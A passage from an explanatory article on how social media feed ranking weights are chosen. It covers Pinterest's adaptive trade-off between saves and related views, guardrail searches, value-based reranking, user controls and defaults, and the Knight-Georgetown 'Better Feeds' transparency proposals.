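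Pinterest first used random combinations for 1.25% of requests and recorded the results. A model then learned to predict, from a user's history and circumstances, how likely each combination was to lead to a save or a related view. For each new request, the system chooses the pair of weights *a* with the highest value of

$$
\alpha\,Q_{\text{related}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{save}}(s,a)
$$

where *s* is the request and each *Q* is the predicted chance of at least one such action. Staff choose *α*, and a small change in it matters. Two-week tests gave these results relative to the old fixed weights, where a successful session is one with at least one important positive action:

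| Change in | *α* = 0.17 | *α* = 0.21 | *α* = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | +2.26% | +1.35% | +0.66% |
| Related views | -0.21% | -0.04% | +0.30% |
| Successful sessions | -0.09% | -0.02% | +0.13% |

The gains seem to come from adapting the weights to each request. When Pinterest gave everyone the average of the weights the system had chosen, saves fell by 0.24%, whereas the adaptive version raised them by 0.12%.

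Staff use forecasts from logged data to decide which values of *α* to test. Zhou and colleagues report that these forecasts agree closely with live results, with correlations as high as 0.999, but each correlation comes from only three settings. The correlations show that forecasts and live results move in the same direction from one setting to the next, but the forecasts can still be wrong about whether a setting helps at all. For the least active users, one setting was forecast to increase saves by 3.12%, but saves fell by 1.42% in the live test. The system also uses only outcomes from the current request, so it doesn't account for whether users will come back next month.

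Other companies could set limits instead of choosing a trade-off. In *ACT* (2025), staff specify guardrails, such as the largest acceptable loss on some metric. A program searches a grid of weights for combinations that meet every guardrail and picks the one with the smallest weights overall. It can repeat the search every day to adjust the weights as the prediction model changes.

Automating one part of a system can leave hand-set numbers in another. During training, *ReAlign* (2026) learns how much each goal should count, but the finished system still multiplies each goal by a "manually specified business importance weight" when it ranks items.

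### Stated values and user controls

Epstein's team found that X's ranking tends to amplify values its users don't share. The team has also built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values each user says she holds. If a user rates caring 5 in importance and achievement 1, a post that a language model labels as mostly about caring would move up, even if she rarely replies to such posts.

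Stanford HAI does not report any trial of whether people are happier with the resulting feeds. Epstein himself warns that such feeds could mostly echo personal tastes. Broad values are also a crude guide to individual posts, since a post labelled "security" could be a warning about a burglar or a speech on border controls. The researchers suggest promoting posts that express values shared across political divides, which would combine this method with bridging.

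Platforms could also let users adjust the ranking themselves, but at most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users touched any control other than the follow button. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

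The most useful control may be the simplest, a button that dismisses a post. Facebook put a small X in the corner of each post and trained a model to predict who would press it. Using these predictions in the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%, according to a 2022 document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People who never press the X benefit too, because the model predicts what they would dismiss. But groups can press such buttons strategically to bury opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much each user's presses count.

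Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix that language models might soon let people ask TikTok for fewer videos about trains. Other workshop participants doubted that many users would write whole sentences, because so few press a button.

### What people still have to choose

None of these methods takes the choice entirely out of human hands:

| Method | What comes from data | What people still choose |
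|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness divided by noise | The weight of each action | What counts as value |
| Anchor action | The value that each action implies | The anchor, the diagram and the starting assumptions |
| Survey predictions | The likely answer for each post | The question, and the weight of the answer |
| Quality scores | A classifier's score for each post | The definition of quality, and its weight |
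| Cross-group approval | How widely people approve of a post | How much breadth counts against other terms |
| Automated search | The weight of each action | The goals, and the trade-off or limits |
| Stated values | How well posts fit a user's values | The list of values, and how much fit counts |
| User controls | What users ask for | The defaults, and how strongly a request counts |

The anchor method, automated search and the rule from Milli and colleagues can replace the hand-set weight on each action. Surveys, quality scores and bridging usually add another term to the weighted sum, and that term needs its own weight. A platform could in principle rank by predicted survey answers alone, but with a correlation of 0.2 it would discard a lot of other information.

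Moving the choice can still be an improvement. Hardly anyone outside a company could argue sensibly about whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 8, but many more people could argue about whether a feed should show posts that users call worth their time, or how much engagement a company should give up to reduce misinformation.

The new choice can also be harder to see, because someone who read only the ranking formula would see a term for users' opinions and miss the reason for the question's wording. Cunningham and colleagues write that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

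### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that would make such choices public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, convened the 16 experts who wrote it. The paper recommends that platforms design feeds for long-term value to users, even if that means continuing to use personal data and some kinds of engagement. It also argues that chronological feeds, which reward accounts that post constantly, are not the only alternative to today's feeds.

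Platforms would have to publish the data and weights used in their ranking, the metrics they use for long-term value, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the ranking. The Digital Services Act requires only an explanation of the main parameters. The requirement about team metrics is unusual and probably important, because a team that earns its bonus for this quarter's engagement has little reason to choose weights whose benefits take two years to appear.

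Users would be able to choose between feeds, at least one of them designed for long-term value. Minors would get that feed by default, or one without personalisation if the platform knows too little about what benefits them. The group recommends the same default for adults in countries outside the United States. Because few people change their settings, the default would matter much more than the choice of feeds.

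Platforms would also have to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months, and publish the combined results for independent auditors to check. The longer duration addresses the weakness of short tests that the YouTube and Facebook cases exposed. At present, a company can run such an experiment and keep an unwelcome result to itself.

Several members of the group, including Stray and Iyer, also wrote the workshop paper with Cunningham, so neither document independently supports the other. The proposals let platforms choose their own metrics for long-term value. A company could choose a measure that amounts to counting visits, but publishing it would at least let outsiders object.

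A twelve-month experiment may be too short. Published accounts show that Facebook users whose feeds were ranked without quality terms were less active after two years, but they don't include a figure for the end of the first year. Longer experiments would show more, but they would be worse for the users kept on the old feed and, like any holdout, would not measure how creators respond.
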